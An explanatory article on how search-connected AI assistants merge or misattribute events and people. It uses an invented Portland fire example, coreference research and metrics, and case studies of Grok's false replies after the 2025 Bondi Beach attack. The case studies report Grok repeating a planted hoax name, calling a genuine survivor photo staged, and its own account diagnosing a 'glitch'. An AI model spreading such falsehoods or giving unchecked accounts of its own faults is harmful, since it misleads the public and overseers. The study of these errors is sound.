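# How AI assistants that read live social media confuse events and people

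## What does it mean for an AI assistant to confuse two events?

Event conflation is an error in which a person or a computer program treats reports of two or more events as reports of one. Search-connected assistants are AI assistants that search news sites and social media before answering, such as ChatGPT and Grok (the assistant on the social network X). They sometimes conflate events that resemble each other. Each runs on a retrieval-grounded model, which is a language model that answers from both what it learned in training and documents it fetches when the user asks a question.

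An invented example shows the error on a small scale. Over one weekend, four posts appear on a social network:

- P1, Saturday 16:10: "Warehouse on fire in Portland, Oregon, three injured"
- P2, Saturday 18:00: "Portland warehouse fire still burning"
- P3, Sunday 09:15: "Warehouse fire in Portland, Maine, eleven injured"
- P4, Sunday 10:00: "Eleven now hurt in Portland warehouse fire"

On Sunday a user asks about the fire in Portland, Oregon, and the assistant replies that injuries there rose from three to eleven. Both numbers are in the posts, but the eleven injured people are in Maine, so the answer is false. The assistant added only the word "rose". This is an easy mistake to make because injury counts often climb in the hours after a fire, and the "now" in P4 looks like an update to an earlier count.

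### From the question to the answer

A model that answers from retrieved text first turns the question into a search query. According to OpenAI's help page *Searching the web with ChatGPT*, ChatGPT typically rewrites a question as one or more targeted queries, sometimes using the user's approximate location or saved memories, and may send narrower queries after the first results arrive. xAI's developer documentation, *X Search*, describes a similar process for Grok, which chooses its own queries and searches X by keyword (sorted by "Top" or "Latest") or by meaning. Grok can also fetch a post with its parent posts and replies.

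The wording of the query affects which posts the search returns. All four posts contain "Portland", "warehouse" and "fire", so a keyword search for those three words can return all four. Adding "Oregon" would exclude both Maine posts. It would also exclude P2, which is about the right fire but doesn't mention the state.

Then the system ranks what it found. *Training Documents Reranker with Search Rubrics for Deep Research Agent* (2026) describes this step in research agents, assistants that search repeatedly until they have enough material and then write a long answer. Each search returns a list of documents, and a program called a reranker orders them by how well they fit the query. Only a selected subset enters the model's context, the text the model works from as it generates a reply.

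Neither xAI nor OpenAI describes a step that sorts the results by event before the model writes its answer, so the four Portland posts can reach the model as a single list, with the state missing from two of them.

### The basic terms, applied to the four posts

An event is one occurrence with its own participants, place and time. The posts concern two events, a fire in Oregon and a fire in Maine. A mention is a stretch of text that refers to an event, person, place or organisation, so each post contains a mention of a fire and a mention of a city. *Event Extraction in Large Language Model* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2025) divides the description of an event into a trigger, the word that most clearly signals that something happened, and arguments, the details of who, what, when and where. In P1 the trigger is "fire", and the arguments include the warehouse, the city and state, and the three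 injured people. P2 has the same trigger but far fewer arguments.

Event coreference resolution is the task of deciding which mentions refer to the same event. Here the correct grouping is P1 with P2 and P3 with P4. A careful reader can infer this because P2 appeared before any of the posts about Maine and P4 repeats the count in P3. Programs compare triggers, arguments and attributes such as time. Li and colleagues identify a central difficulty as partial overlap, where two mentions share some of these features but not others. Any two of the Portland posts overlap in this way.

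Entity linking is the task of deciding which known person, place or organisation a name refers to. For P2 and P4, that means deciding which Portland each one refers to. A program that links the "Portland" in P4 to Oregon is likely to merge the fires. The two tasks are still separate, because if two warehouses in Portland, Oregon, had burned that weekend, a program could link every name correctly and still merge the fires.

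A false merge groups mentions of different events or entities together, as when an assistant puts all four posts in one group. A false split separates mentions of the same event or entity. If the assistant separates P1 and P2, it may report two fires in Oregon. Misbinding attaches a true fact to the wrong event, person or place, as when the assistant attaches the count of eleven to the Oregon fire. False merges tend to cause misbinding, but an assistant can also misbind a fact while keeping the two events separate.

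### Five errors that look alike

The answer about rising injuries is one of five errors that are easy to mistake for each other. The table compares them with two other errors, invention and repeating a false source. Some rows assume details that are not in the four posts.

| Error | A wrong answer about the Oregon fire | Where the wrong part comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Merging two events | Injuries rose from three to eleven. | P1 and P4, taken as one story |
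| Moving one detail between events | Warehouses burned in both Portlands, and the Oregon fire injured eleven people. | P3, with its count moved to the other fire |
| Confusing two people or places with one name | Portland's mayor visited the site (with the name of the mayor in Maine). | A correct page about the other city |
| Placing footage in the wrong event | A clip of the Maine fire, offered as a view of the Oregon fire. | A genuine video |
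| Giving an old state of the right event | On Sunday night: the fire is still burning (crews put it out at noon). | P2, which was true on Saturday |
| Invention | The fire injured nineteen people. | No source at all |
| Repeating a false source | The fire injured three people (the true number was five). | P1, which was wrong from the start |

In a merger, the second event disappears from the answer. Lee, Ye and Choi (2024), in *AmbigDocs*, studied the equivalent problem for names. They gave language models a question containing an ambiguous name, along with documents about several entities that share the name, and sorted the replies into five types. Suppose the user had asked only about "the Portland warehouse fire". A complete answer would give three injured for Oregon and eleven for Maine. A partial answer would give one of those numbers with its state, and an ambiguous answer would give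 one number with no state. The fourth type is no answer. The fifth, a merged answer, would give several numbers without matching them to the fires. Lee, Ye and Choi consider this type potentially the most problematic.

The Portland answer is worse than a merged answer in their sense, because it also asserts a relation between the numbers. Chiang and Lee (2024), in *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, illustrate a false relation between true facts with the claim that Tokyo has about 14 million inhabitants because Mount Fuji is the highest mountain in Japan. They excluded errors of this kind from their measurements.

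An assistant can also recognize two events as separate and still attach a detail from one to the other. *Can Structural Cues Save LLMs?* (Lee, Lim and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with mixed news coverage of two wildfires, the Dixie Fire and the Bootleg Fire. Asked how many people the Dixie Fire injured, a model may answer with the eight firefighters injured in the Bootleg Fire. It may also give an outdated figure for the Dixie Fire, because fewer articles support the latest report than an older one. Preferring newer reports would address this second error, but it wouldn't correct the Portland answer and could even encourage it, since the Maine posts are the newest of the four.

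An assistant can confuse people or places that share a name even when there is no second event. Chiang and Lee asked Llama-2-13b-chat, a model from 2023, for a biography of Dick Hanley. The biography said he was born in 1936 and died in 1970. The birth year belongs to a swimmer, and the death to a different Dick Hanley, known from American football. Wikipedia supports each fact in the biography, but together they describe a man who never existed.

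A video of a burning warehouse may show nothing that identifies the city. The assistant then relies on the accompanying text, which may be a wrong caption from someone who reposted the video. In xAI's search tool for developers, the model can't view images and videos in posts unless developers turn on the settings for them, so by default it has little besides that text to use. Grok misidentified genuine video after the December 2025 attack at Bondi Beach in Sydney.

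All five errors differ from invention because they start from real material. *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (2025) distinguishes fabricated content, one of its listed error types, from an answer in which the model treated facts about two defendants as related and wrongly combined them.

Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*. They asked six chatbots questions based on same-day BBC reporting. In many of the errors, the chatbot retrieved an article on the right topic but with different details, then reported that article faithfully. They distinguish this from conventional hallucination, writing that the model "answers the wrong question correctly". Their eight error categories include one for facts attached to the wrong person, organisation or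 location and one for confused or outdated times. No category is specific to merging two events, so any such errors in their data are counted under other categories.

Repeating a false source is also different from confusing two events. If P1's count of three injured is wrong, an assistant that reports three has still matched the post to the right fire and copied the number correctly. Sorting the posts by event would not have prevented this error, because the assistant needed a better source.

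### Why a citation check can pass a conflated answer

Developers often try to catch errors by checking an answer against its citations. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) separates whether a claim is true from whether the cited source supports it, two questions that such checks can treat as one. An answer that confuses two events can be wrong even when the cited sources support its claims.

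*AtomCite* (2026), a recent checker, extracts each claim from an answer along with the page cited for it, tests the claim against that page, and then keeps the claim, changes its citation or removes it. Suppose the Portland answer is "A warehouse fire in Portland, Oregon, injured three people on Saturday [P1]. By Sunday morning, the Portland warehouse fire had left eleven people hurt [P4]." Each post supports the sentence that cites it. *AtomCite* also flags claims that contradict each other, but three people injured on Saturday and eleven by Sunday are compatible.

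Whether a checker catches the confusion depends largely on how the second sentence is written. If the sentence had repeated "Oregon", a strict checker could have flagged that P4 doesn't mention a state. If it had cited P3, the checker could have found the word "Maine" there. Some checkers also split sentences into smaller claims, which can drop a qualifier like "Oregon". *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, found no criterion in the literature it reviewed for when splitting a claim preserves its truth.

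Chiang and Lee show how large the effect can be on FActScore, a widely used measure of the share of facts in a text that are supported. The Dick Hanley biography scores 100%. Across 100 biographies by the same model, human annotators gave a score of 94.8% when they checked each fact alone, and 78.4% when all the facts that seemed to concern one person had to match one person's Wikipedia page. Chiang and Lee argue that citation checks have the same problem, but they never saw a false biography with a high citation score, because the models they tested supported only 55% to 73% of their statements with citations. Such cases would be easier to produce with models that cite better.

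False and outdated sources get past the same checks. Ben Avraham, Li and colleagues (2026) call this the "Citation-Alignment Fallacy" in *DREAM*. They wrote 15 pairs of claims, one true and one false, and gave each claim a source that supported it. As they replaced more of the true claims with false ones, an existing citation checker's score did not change. The design nearly guaranteed this result, since every false claim had a supporting source, but it does show that the checker measures only whether a source supports a claim. Their own method searches for outside evidence on each claim, regardless of its citation, and its score fell as the number of false claims rose.

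A fresh search would help less with the Portland answer, because anyone who looks up whether eleven people were hurt in a Portland warehouse fire will find genuine reports that they were. Chiang and Lee propose checking facts in groups. Their measure, D-FActScore, groups the facts that a reader would take to be about one individual, finds the single entity that best fits the group, and accepts only evidence about that entity.

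To apply the method to the fires, a checker would split the Portland answer into three facts: a warehouse burned in Portland, Oregon; three people were injured; and eleven people were injured. All three pass when checked one at a time against all four posts. Checked as a group, they fit the Oregon fire best, but P1 and P2 support only two of them. This check requires knowing that P1 and P2 are the posts about Oregon. Wikipedia already gives each Dick Hanley his own page, but nobody has sorted posts that are a few hours old, so the checker has to solve the same coreference problem that the assistant got wrong.

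## What went wrong when Grok answered questions about the Bondi Beach attack?

On the evening of 14 December 2025, two gunmen attacked a Hanukkah celebration at Bondi Beach in Sydney and killed 15 people. When X users asked Grok about the attack in the hours that followed, it gave a series of wrong answers. Some linked real material to the wrong event, like the Portland answer. Others repeated a hoax, and a few had nothing to do with the question.

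### Two shootings less than eleven hours apart

Another mass shooting was still in the news when the Bondi attack began at about 6:40 p.m. on Sunday, Sydney time. At about 4 p.m. on Saturday, local time, a gunman at Brown University in Providence, Rhode Island, had killed two students and wounded nine others. It was then 8 a.m. on Sunday in Sydney, so both shootings happened on the same date by Sydney time.

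Gizmodo's *Grok Is Glitching and Spewing Misinformation About The Bondi Beach Shooting* (2025), the fullest early account of Grok's replies, reported that Grok seemed to be confusing information about the two shootings. Engadget's *Grok is spreading inaccurate info again* described the same confusion. Of Grok's errors that day, this one is the most similar to the Portland answer. It is also the worst documented, because neither outlet quotes a reply or explains which details Grok mixed up. Engadget credits Gizmodo with spotting Grok's errors first, so the two reports may rest partly on the same posts.

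Without the wording of the exchange, it is hard to classify the error. If Grok added up the victims of both shootings, it merged two events. If it described the Brown shooting correctly but gave the death toll from Sydney, it attached one detail to the wrong event. If it gave an accurate summary of Bondi to a user who had asked about Brown, it correctly answered a different question.

### The video and the photograph

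Many of the documented errors concern Ahmed al Ahmed, a 43-year-old bystander who tackled one of the gunmen and took his weapon. Video of the struggle was on X about an hour later, according to Indicator, a publication that covers online deception. When a user asked for the story behind the video, Grok called it "an old viral video of a man climbing a palm tree" and said that a falling branch had damaged a parked car and that the scene might be staged. The news agency AFP reviewed this post, and its report appeared in The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper. EBU Spotlight's *The Bondi Beach terror attack* notes that news organisations and the authorities in Sydney had verified the clip.

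A second video showed the gunmen exchanging fire with police. Grok attributed it to Cyclone Alfred, a storm that had hit Australia earlier in 2025, and withdrew the claim only after a user asked it to look again. Gizmodo reported that the post clearly stated what the video showed. The text alone would have led to the right answer, so a missing or unreadable video can't fully explain this error.

Grok also misidentified a photograph of the injured al Ahmed as one of an Israeli hostage whom Hamas had seized on 7 October 2023. According to AFP, the reply cited credible news organisations such as CNN and stated that Hamas had held the hostage for more than 700 days. These citations may have supported what Grok wrote about the hostage, but they couldn't show that he was the man in the photograph.

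In another reply, Grok called an authentic photograph of a wounded survivor "staged" or "fake", according to AFP, which cites NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation. Users were already claiming that the survivor was an actor, and they shared Grok's reply as support. Grok may have picked up the claim from their posts, but AFP's report doesn't establish this.

### The "Edward Crabtree" hoax

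Grok also told users that the man who disarmed the gunman was Edward Crabtree, an IT professional from Sydney. Full Fact's *Man who tackled Bondi Beach suspect misidentified online* found no credible report that anyone of that name was involved. The name came from a website called The Daily, whose owner registered its domain on the day of the attack. The site imitated the name of The Daily Aus, a genuine Australian outlet, which disowned the site in *Fake Daily Aus website spreads Bondi attack disinformation*.

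The article on the site purported to be an interview with Crabtree in his hospital bed. It had many signs of fabrication:

- According to EBU Spotlight, the photograph of its supposed reporter, "Rebecca Chen", changed whenever a reader reloaded the page.
- AAP's *Website spreads falsehoods about Bondi Beach hero's identity* found that the article dated the attack to 2:47 p.m. on Saturday, more than a day too early.
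- The prime minister supposedly visited Crabtree on Sunday morning, hours before the attack, as Net FM's *The sick trick played on the world hours after Bondi shooting* pointed out.

An analysis by the news site Crikey, republished by Startup Daily as *How AI played a central role in spreading misinformation* (2025), gives the most precise timeline. The article was on X by 9:46 p.m. on Sunday, and Grok first named Crabtree at 12:25 a.m. on Monday. Correct information had been available since about 11 p.m., when, according to Indicator, the television network 7News identified al Ahmed and experts first warned about the site.

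For about the next hour, Grok repeated the false name to several people. It then began giving both names, and later called the Crabtree story "AI-generated fake news". But at 4 a.m. it was still occasionally presenting the story as true.

Users contributed to the confusion. Information Age, an Australian technology publication, traced what appears to be the first error to two people who objected to a viral post about al Ahmed. One asked Grok for the rescuer's real name, and Grok answered correctly. The other then gave Grok the contents of the fake article, and it named Crabtree. Another user, who had already claimed that Crabtree was the rescuer, asked Grok who Crabtree was, apparently to get support for the claim. That question assumes its own answer, so it is a harder test than a neutral question about the man in the video. Net FM also describes a user who gave Grok the right name, which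 Grok "corrected" to Crabtree.

Grok's error came from a planted false article rather than a conflation, since there was no second rescuer or attack to confuse with the first. Grok connected the article to the right attack and the right man in the video, but copied a false name from it. Grouping sources by event would have placed the article alongside the genuine reports, which might at least have exposed the disagreement over the name. The article's new domain and wrong date were both good reasons to reject it.

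### Sorting the replies

The table applies the categories from the Portland example to Grok's replies. Several categories fit only loosely because the published accounts leave out the material Grok used.

| Grok's reply | Closest kind of error | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed Bondi with Brown University | Merging two events, or moving one detail between them | The wording of the reply |
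| Described al Ahmed's video as a man climbing a palm tree | Placing footage in the wrong event, or invention | Whether a palm-tree video exists |
| Attributed the police shoot-out to Cyclone Alfred | Placing footage in the wrong event | Why Grok didn't follow the text of the post |
| Took al Ahmed for an Israeli hostage | Placing a photograph in the wrong event, and mistaking one man for another | What the cited news reports contained |
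| Called a survivor's photograph staged | Repeating a false source, or invention | Whether Grok drew on users' posts |
| Named Edward Crabtree as the rescuer | Repeating a false source | Which replies used search results and which used text from users |
| Gave a toll of four dead and eleven injured | Giving an old state of the right event, or repeating a false source | Where the numbers came from |

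The last row comes from a Crabtree reply that Information Age quotes. Its numbers could have come from an early news report or from the fake article.

EBU Spotlight reports that people searching Facebook for one of the alleged gunmen found an unrelated Sydney man with the same first and last name and circulated his photograph. Grok did not confuse two people with the same name in any of the replies above, but an assistant that searched X that night could have retrieved posts that already contained the mistake.

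### Could a technical fault explain the replies?

Grok also gave wrong answers that morning to questions unrelated to the Bondi attack. Gizmodo reports that one user asked about the technology company Oracle and received a summary of the shooting. Another asked about the abortion pill mifepristone and got information about using acetaminophen, a painkiller, in pregnancy. When asked to check a claim about a British law enforcement initiative, Grok discussed Kamala Harris's chances of running for president again. Information Age found that Grok mentioned Crabtree in a reply to someone asking about creating a children's book.

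These replies suggest a fault in the software around the model. That software gathers the user's question, the surrounding thread and any search results, passes them to the model, and returns the answer to the user. If it supplied material from someone else's conversation, or sent an answer to the wrong user, Grok could appear to confuse two events even though the model had not. The palm-tree reply fits this explanation. It describes a specific scene, mentions a search and expresses uncertainty, so it might have been a reasonable answer about a different video.

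The timing is also consistent with a fault. Gizmodo's "Sunday morning" must be American time, since the attack took place on Sunday evening in Sydney. The Crabtree replies between 12:25 and 4 a.m. in Sydney came between 8:25 a.m. and noon in New York, roughly the same period as the off-topic answers.

A fault doesn't explain everything, however. The fake article and the users who promoted it are enough to explain most of the Crabtree replies. People ask about both mifepristone and acetaminophen in connection with pregnancy, so that error looks more like a bad search than a misdelivered answer. The hostage error may not have been unique to Grok. An anonymous commenter on Hacker News, a technology forum, reported that Google's Gemini 3 Pro had also linked the photograph to the October 7 attacks, though one such comment is weak evidence.

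Either explanation could account for Grok's confusion of the Bondi Beach attack with the Brown shooting. A model might merge the two shootings because they were similar, while a faulty system might swap them just because many people were asking about both. Grok's full replies could help show which happened, since an accurate account of the wrong shooting would suggest a swap, and an account that mixed details from both would suggest a merger.

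xAI has offered no public explanation in any of these accounts. Gizmodo, AFP and Information Age all asked for one and received the same automatic response, "Legacy Media Lies". The company had been more forthcoming in July 2025, after Grok praised Hitler and repeated extremist claims. Gizmodo reported at the time that xAI blamed a software change, with the episode lasting 16 hours. A statement from the Grok account, which Willison (2025) reproduced on his technology blog, attributed the behaviour partly to an instruction to follow the user's tone and context. This instruction had led Grok to give priority to earlier posts in a thread. The July episode makes a context-handling problem in December more plausible, but nobody has shown that the same instruction was involved.

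Grok malfunctioned in a different way in August 2026. *Grok users report nonsensical responses from the chatbot* (The American Bazaar, 2026) describes a user who asked for a PDF and received paragraphs of random words, beginning "match it without and your they and two for planets". The reports concerned Grok Lite from 19 August, and there were no similar reports from Grok accounts on X. The December replies were coherent, and most were about identifiable subjects. A fluent answer about the wrong subject suggests a problem with the material the model received or with where the answer went, while random words suggest a failure as the model was producing text.

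One error from August was closer to those in December. Gizmodo's *Grok Is Having a Hard Time* mentions a user whose source links led instead to sites about reinforcement learning research. The only explanation was a post calling the gibberish a "rare temporary generation glitch". The American Bazaar treats the post as a company statement, but Gizmodo notes that it came from the Grok account itself and warns against relying on a chatbot to diagnose its own fault.

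### Screenshots without a total

The public evidence about Bondi consists mainly of replies that journalists and users shared. People are more likely to share striking errors than correct answers, so these examples can't show how often Grok was wrong. They also don't include logs of what Grok searched for and what text it received. Startup Daily's article says that Grok's answers never link to their sources and rarely name them, which makes it hard for outsiders to trace where its claims came from. The article also says that Grok's false claims probably didn't spread far, and that Grok was a minor contributor to the misinformation around the attack.

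A larger sample of Grok's replies was feasible because Grok replies in public on X. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) drew on about 130,000 posts from the first days of that conflict. For Bondi, Indicator counted 358 notes about al Ahmed and the hoax over three days in Community Notes, X's crowdsourced fact-checking system, but none of the accounts of the attack gives a comparable count of Grok's replies.

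### Similar errors in 2026

In July 2026, Google's AI Overview, the generated summary above its search results, stated that Anna Mae's Bakery in Millbank, Ontario, would close on 31 July. PPC Land (2026), citing CBC News, reports that the bakery due to close was another of the same name, in Illinois. This error was misbinding, because the summary attached a single closure to the wrong bakery rather than merging two closures. The owner of the Ontario bakery spent the following days correcting the mistake with customers.

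In an earlier case, after the crash of Air India Flight 171 in June 2025, Google's AI Overview said the aircraft was an Airbus when it was a Boeing. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1097* attributes the error to references to Airbus as Boeing's competitor. Google acknowledged the mistake and removed the answer.

In the clearest 2026 case of assistants confusing two similar events, ChatGPT and three Gemini models were given a link to a video of a "Unite the Kingdom" march from September 2025, and all four identified it as the march of the same name in May 2026. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking organisation, found the error when it asked ChatGPT, Grok and the three Gemini models neutral questions about claims it was investigating. One Gemini model repeated the error after Full Fact had published its correction.

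Full Fact recorded 39 major errors in five months, most of them about images or video. None is clearly a written answer that merges reports of two events. The closest is a reply in which Grok treated a real but unrelated lease notice from Manchester City Council as evidence of early preparations for a government project, Number 10 North.

OpenAI argued that Full Fact's tests did not reproduce the usual ChatGPT experience because they used a developer interface, and that giving the models links to posts instead of the image or video files affected the results. Google said the Gemini models tested were out of date, and that Gemini had consistently debunked the same claims in Google's own tests on the Gemini website. These objections matter most for the footage errors, where a model may never have received the video. Full Fact didn't publish the total number of questions, so readers can't calculate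 an error rate from the 39 errors it reported.

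## When do two reports describe the same event?

To tell two warehouse fires apart, a person or program needs a rule for deciding when two reports describe the same fire. Philosophers call such a rule an identity criterion and have proposed several for events in general. Computational linguists have built programs that apply rougher rules to text.

### Criteria for event identity

The philosopher Donald Davidson proposed that two events are the same event if they have the same causes and effects. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Events*, he later abandoned this for W. V. O. Quine's view, which identifies events by their place and time.

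An invented attack shows how these criteria work. Gunmen shoot people in a market at noon, then in a railway station two kilometres away at 12:20. The first radio bulletin reports four deaths, and the evening bulletin reports nine.

Under Davidson's first criterion, the two shootings are different events because they killed different people, even though the gunmen's plan caused both. The attack as a whole is a third event, with the effects of both shootings. This result is reasonable, but early reports rarely contain the information about causes needed to reach it. The criterion is also close to circular, because causes and effects are usually events themselves, so anyone who applies it must already be able to tell some events apart. Mellor (1998), in *Events and facts*, notes that such criteria may only relate events to each other, and that we may still need people and things to identify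 some events first. In a news report, the name of a victim or a building can identify an event in this way.

Quine's criterion is easier to apply because most reports give a place and a time. The market and the station are different places, so there were two shootings. But a post about "a shooting in the city centre at lunchtime" could describe either one, or both. Different events can also share a place and time, an objection that the encyclopedia article *Event Theory* attributes to Myles Brand and David Lewis. For example, the shooting at the station and the evacuation could take place in the same hall during the same ten minutes without being one event.

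Jaegwon Kim's theory avoids this problem by defining an event as an object having a property at a time. Shooting and evacuating are different properties, so a shooting and an evacuation are different events. But stabbing and killing are also different properties, so the theory counts Brutus's stabbing of Caesar and his killing of Caesar as two events. Critics find this too fine-grained, and it would be a poor rule for news, because articles about the same event often differ in whether they call it a "shooting" or a "killing".

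The rising death toll isn't a problem for Davidson's or Quine's criteria. The attack's causes, effects, place and time don't depend on what the first bulletin said, so both bulletins describe one attack and the first was incomplete. These criteria apply to events, but a reader has only reports. Someone who sees "four dead" and later "nine dead" can't tell from the numbers whether the second report is an update or describes another attack.

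While marking up news articles to train programs, Hovy, Mitamura and colleagues (2013) found that a choice between "same" and "different" left too many cases unclear. *Events are Not Simple* therefore allows three degrees of identity. Two mentions are fully identical if the participants, place and time are the same or compatible, as far as one can tell from the text. They are partially identical if they share a core but one adds information that the other lacks. Otherwise they are not identical.

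Partial identity has two main forms. A member is one of a set of similar events, like one party out of three. A subevent is a step in a larger event, like the detonation in a bombing. Each shooting is a member if an article describes "the attacks" on the market and the station, but a subevent if it describes "the attack" as one planned operation across the city. In both cases, a program can connect the station shooting to the whole without treating the station's death toll as the total.

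Hovy and colleagues illustrate disagreements over numbers with a real report of fighting between two Kurdish groups in northern Iraq. A radio station run by one side said that more than 80 of the other side's fighters had died, while an official from that side put the number at 11. Both were describing the same battle. Hovy and colleagues link each number to the person or outlet that reported it, so that a contradiction between two speakers doesn't count as evidence of two battles. Linking each number to the time of its bulletin could similarly keep a rising toll from being mistaken for separate events.

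The weak point is the word "compatible". P4 ("Eleven now hurt in Portland warehouse fire") is compatible with P1's fire in Portland, Oregon, so anyone who compared only those two posts could reasonably judge them fully identical. The evidence against the match is in P3.

### From pairs to groups

Most programs for event coreference resolution start by comparing mentions in pairs. *Synergetic Event Understanding* (Min, Guo and colleagues, 2024) builds on a typical system. RoBERTa, a language model much smaller than those behind chatbots, converts each mention and its context into a list of numbers. The system uses these numbers to find likely matches for each mention, and a classifier then scores each candidate pair.

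Finding candidate pairs first saves a lot of work. Four posts form six pairs, but 1,000 posts form 499,500. In "2*n is better than n^2", Ahmed, Nath and colleagues (2023) use a fast filter based on word matching to remove pairs before a slower model scores the rest.

The program must then turn the scores into groups. Suppose it gives the Portland posts these invented scores, where 1 means certainly the same fire:

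| Pair | Score | Same fire? |
|---|---|---|
| P1 and P2 | 0.9 | Yes |
| P3 and P4 | 0.9 | Yes |
| P2 and P4 | 0.7 | No |
| P1 and P4 | 0.4 | No |
| P2 and P3 | 0.3 | No |
| P1 and P3 | 0.1 | No |

The simplest method links every pair that scores above 0.5 and puts all connected posts in one group. Here it gets five of the six pairs right but wrongly links P2 and P4, which both leave out the state. Because P2 is also linked to P1, and P4 to P3, all four posts end up in one group, even though P1 and P3 name different states and have the lowest score in the table. If each fire had ten posts, a single wrong link would create 100 wrong pairs.

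A more cautious method joins two groups only if the average score between them is high enough. The four scores between the Oregon posts and the Maine posts average 0.375, so the fires stay separate. But this method can also fail to join two groups of reports that describe the same event in very different words.

### Scoring the result

Researchers often score a grouping with B-cubed, which Bagga and Baldwin introduced in 1998. For each mention, precision is the share of its assigned group that belongs with it, and recall is the share of its true group that the program placed with it. The mention itself counts in both. The program's overall precision and recall are the averages over all mentions, and F1 combines them as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall).

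If a program merges all four Portland posts, each post is in a group of four, and only two of those posts concern its fire. Precision is therefore 2/4, or 0.5. Recall is 1, because each post is grouped with every other post about its fire, and F1 is 0.67. If the program instead separates P1 from P2 but keeps P3 with P4, no group mixes posts about different fires, so precision is 1. P1 and P2 each have a recall of 0.5 and P3 and P4 each have a recall of 1, so average recall is 0.75. F1 is then 0.86.

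The table adds two more groupings and gives the F1 for MUC, an older measure that counts how many links a program would have to add or remove.

| Groups | B-cubed precision | B-cubed recall | B-cubed F1 | MUC F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four together | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| P1, P2 and P4 together; P3 alone | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| P1 alone; P2 alone; P3 and P4 together | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.67 |
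| All four apart | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.00 |

When four posts describe two events, with two posts about each, B-cubed F1 is the same whether all four are grouped together or all are kept separate. These errors are not equally bad for an assistant. Keeping the posts separate might make its answer repetitive or cause it to miss an update, while grouping them together could lead it to claim falsely that injuries rose from three to eleven. Precision is therefore more useful for judging the risk of conflation.

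MUC even reverses the order of two rows, scoring the merger of all four posts (0.80) above the separation of P1 from P2 (0.67), because the whole merger takes only one extra link. Most papers report CoNLL F1, the average of MUC, B-cubed and CEAF, which matches each of the program's groups to at most one true group. A program can therefore get a high CoNLL score even if it tends to merge too much.

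### What the datasets test

A dataset can test for false merges only if it contains events that are easy to merge. The first widely used collection, the Event Coreference Bank (ECB) of 2010, was weak in this respect. When a topic covers only one earthquake, a program can link every mention of "earthquake" and be right. ECB+, the extended version of 2014, added a second subtopic to each topic, as described in *Generalizing Cross-Document Event Coreference Resolution Across Multiple Corpora* (Bugert, Reimers and Gurevych, 2020). One topic covers two magnitude-6.1 earthquakes in Indonesia, in 2009 and 2013.

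The Gun Violence Corpus (GVC) of 2018 goes further by covering only shootings. *Okay, Let's Do This!* (2024) explains that topics in ECB+ largely have their own vocabularies, while the articles in GVC share one, so the same words can refer to many different incidents. The Football Coreference Corpus covers tournaments, and many of its links connect mentions in different subtopics. SemEval-2018 Task 5, a competition for language-processing systems, required systems to count the incidents that matched a question, so a false merge could make the count too low and a false split could make it too high.

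Zhukova, Ruas and colleagues (2026), in *Piecing Together Cross-Document Coreference Resolution Datasets*, converted 12 English datasets to one format and compared them. They also tested a simple program that groups mentions whose main words have the same dictionary form. This program would merge all four Portland posts, since the main word in each is "fire". The table combines the paper's results with the datasets' original sizes, which come from *A Rationale-centric Counterfactual Data Augmentation Method for Cross-Document Event Coreference Resolution* (Ding, Min and colleagues, 2024) and *Focus on what matters* (Held, Iter and Jurafsky, 2021).

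| Dataset | Articles | Event mentions | Coreference links | Average number of groups sharing a main word | CoNLL F1 from word matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECB+ | 982 | 6,833 | 26,712 | 2.22 | 60.9 |
| Gun Violence Corpus | 510 | 7,298 | 29,398 | 16.48 | 52.6 |
| Football Coreference Corpus | 451 | 3,563 | 145,272 | 4.32 | 64.7 |

The scores in the last column come from tests that linked mentions only within a subtopic. When Zhukova and colleagues let the program link mentions across subtopics, its score on the football corpus fell from 64.7 to 41.0. On ECB+ it fell only from 60.9 to 59.6, which is surprising for a dataset designed around pairs of similar events. The drop may be small because about two-thirds of the mentions in their version of ECB+ are people, places and other entities.

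Word matching looks much better in some older papers. Min and colleagues cite a B-cubed F1 of 77.8 for it on ECB+, while Zhukova and colleagues found 62.1. Much of this gap probably comes from events with only one mention, which Zhukova and colleagues left out. *Argument-Centric Causal Intervention Method for Mitigating Bias in Cross-Document Event Coreference Resolution* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the ECB+ test set has 1,780 mentions of 805 events, 623 of them mentioned only once. A program that never linked any mentions would have perfect precision and a recall of 805/1,780, for an F1 of 62. On the GVC test set, which has 1,008 mentions of 194 events, the same program would get only 32.

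Researchers can also remove the hardest part of a dataset by the way they use it. Ahmed and colleagues compared GVC mentions only within subtopics, because the corpus has no links across subtopics. This saves time, but the program is never tested on telling similar shootings apart. Yao and colleagues used the same set-up and list 10,660 pairs for the GVC test set, about 2% of all the pairs its mentions could form. Their results on GVC therefore mainly show how well a program sorts mentions already known to come from related articles, whereas an assistant may get search results that mix related and unrelated articles.

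Two other gaps matter for live posts. Only three of the 12 datasets include the near-identical cases that Hovy and colleagues described, and ECB+ links two mentions only when the events match in every detail. Zhukova and colleagues also list social media and emerging news sources among the text types that are still underrepresented.

### Why shared words mislead trained systems

Trigger words are a useful clue. Yao and colleagues found that in the training data for both ECB+ and GVC, mentions of the same event tend to have similar triggers, while mentions of different events usually don't. A model trained on these examples can therefore do well by comparing triggers and making little use of who, where and when. This shortcut fails when two different events have the same type, because their triggers match and only the other details differ.

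Min and colleagues found the same pattern when they counted the wrong links made by the system they started from, a reproduction of the one by Held, Iter and Jurafsky. On ECB+, 1,775 of 2,077 wrong links joined events of the same type with different details, as did 1,412 of 1,425 on GVC and all 38,522 on the football corpus.

Reports of different events can share many details by chance. Articles about both Indonesian earthquakes gave a magnitude of 6.1, cited the US Geological Survey, described damaged buildings and injured people, and recalled the tsunami of 2004. The date and province (Aceh or West Papua) distinguish the two earthquakes, but an article may mention these only once, far from the sentence that a program is comparing.

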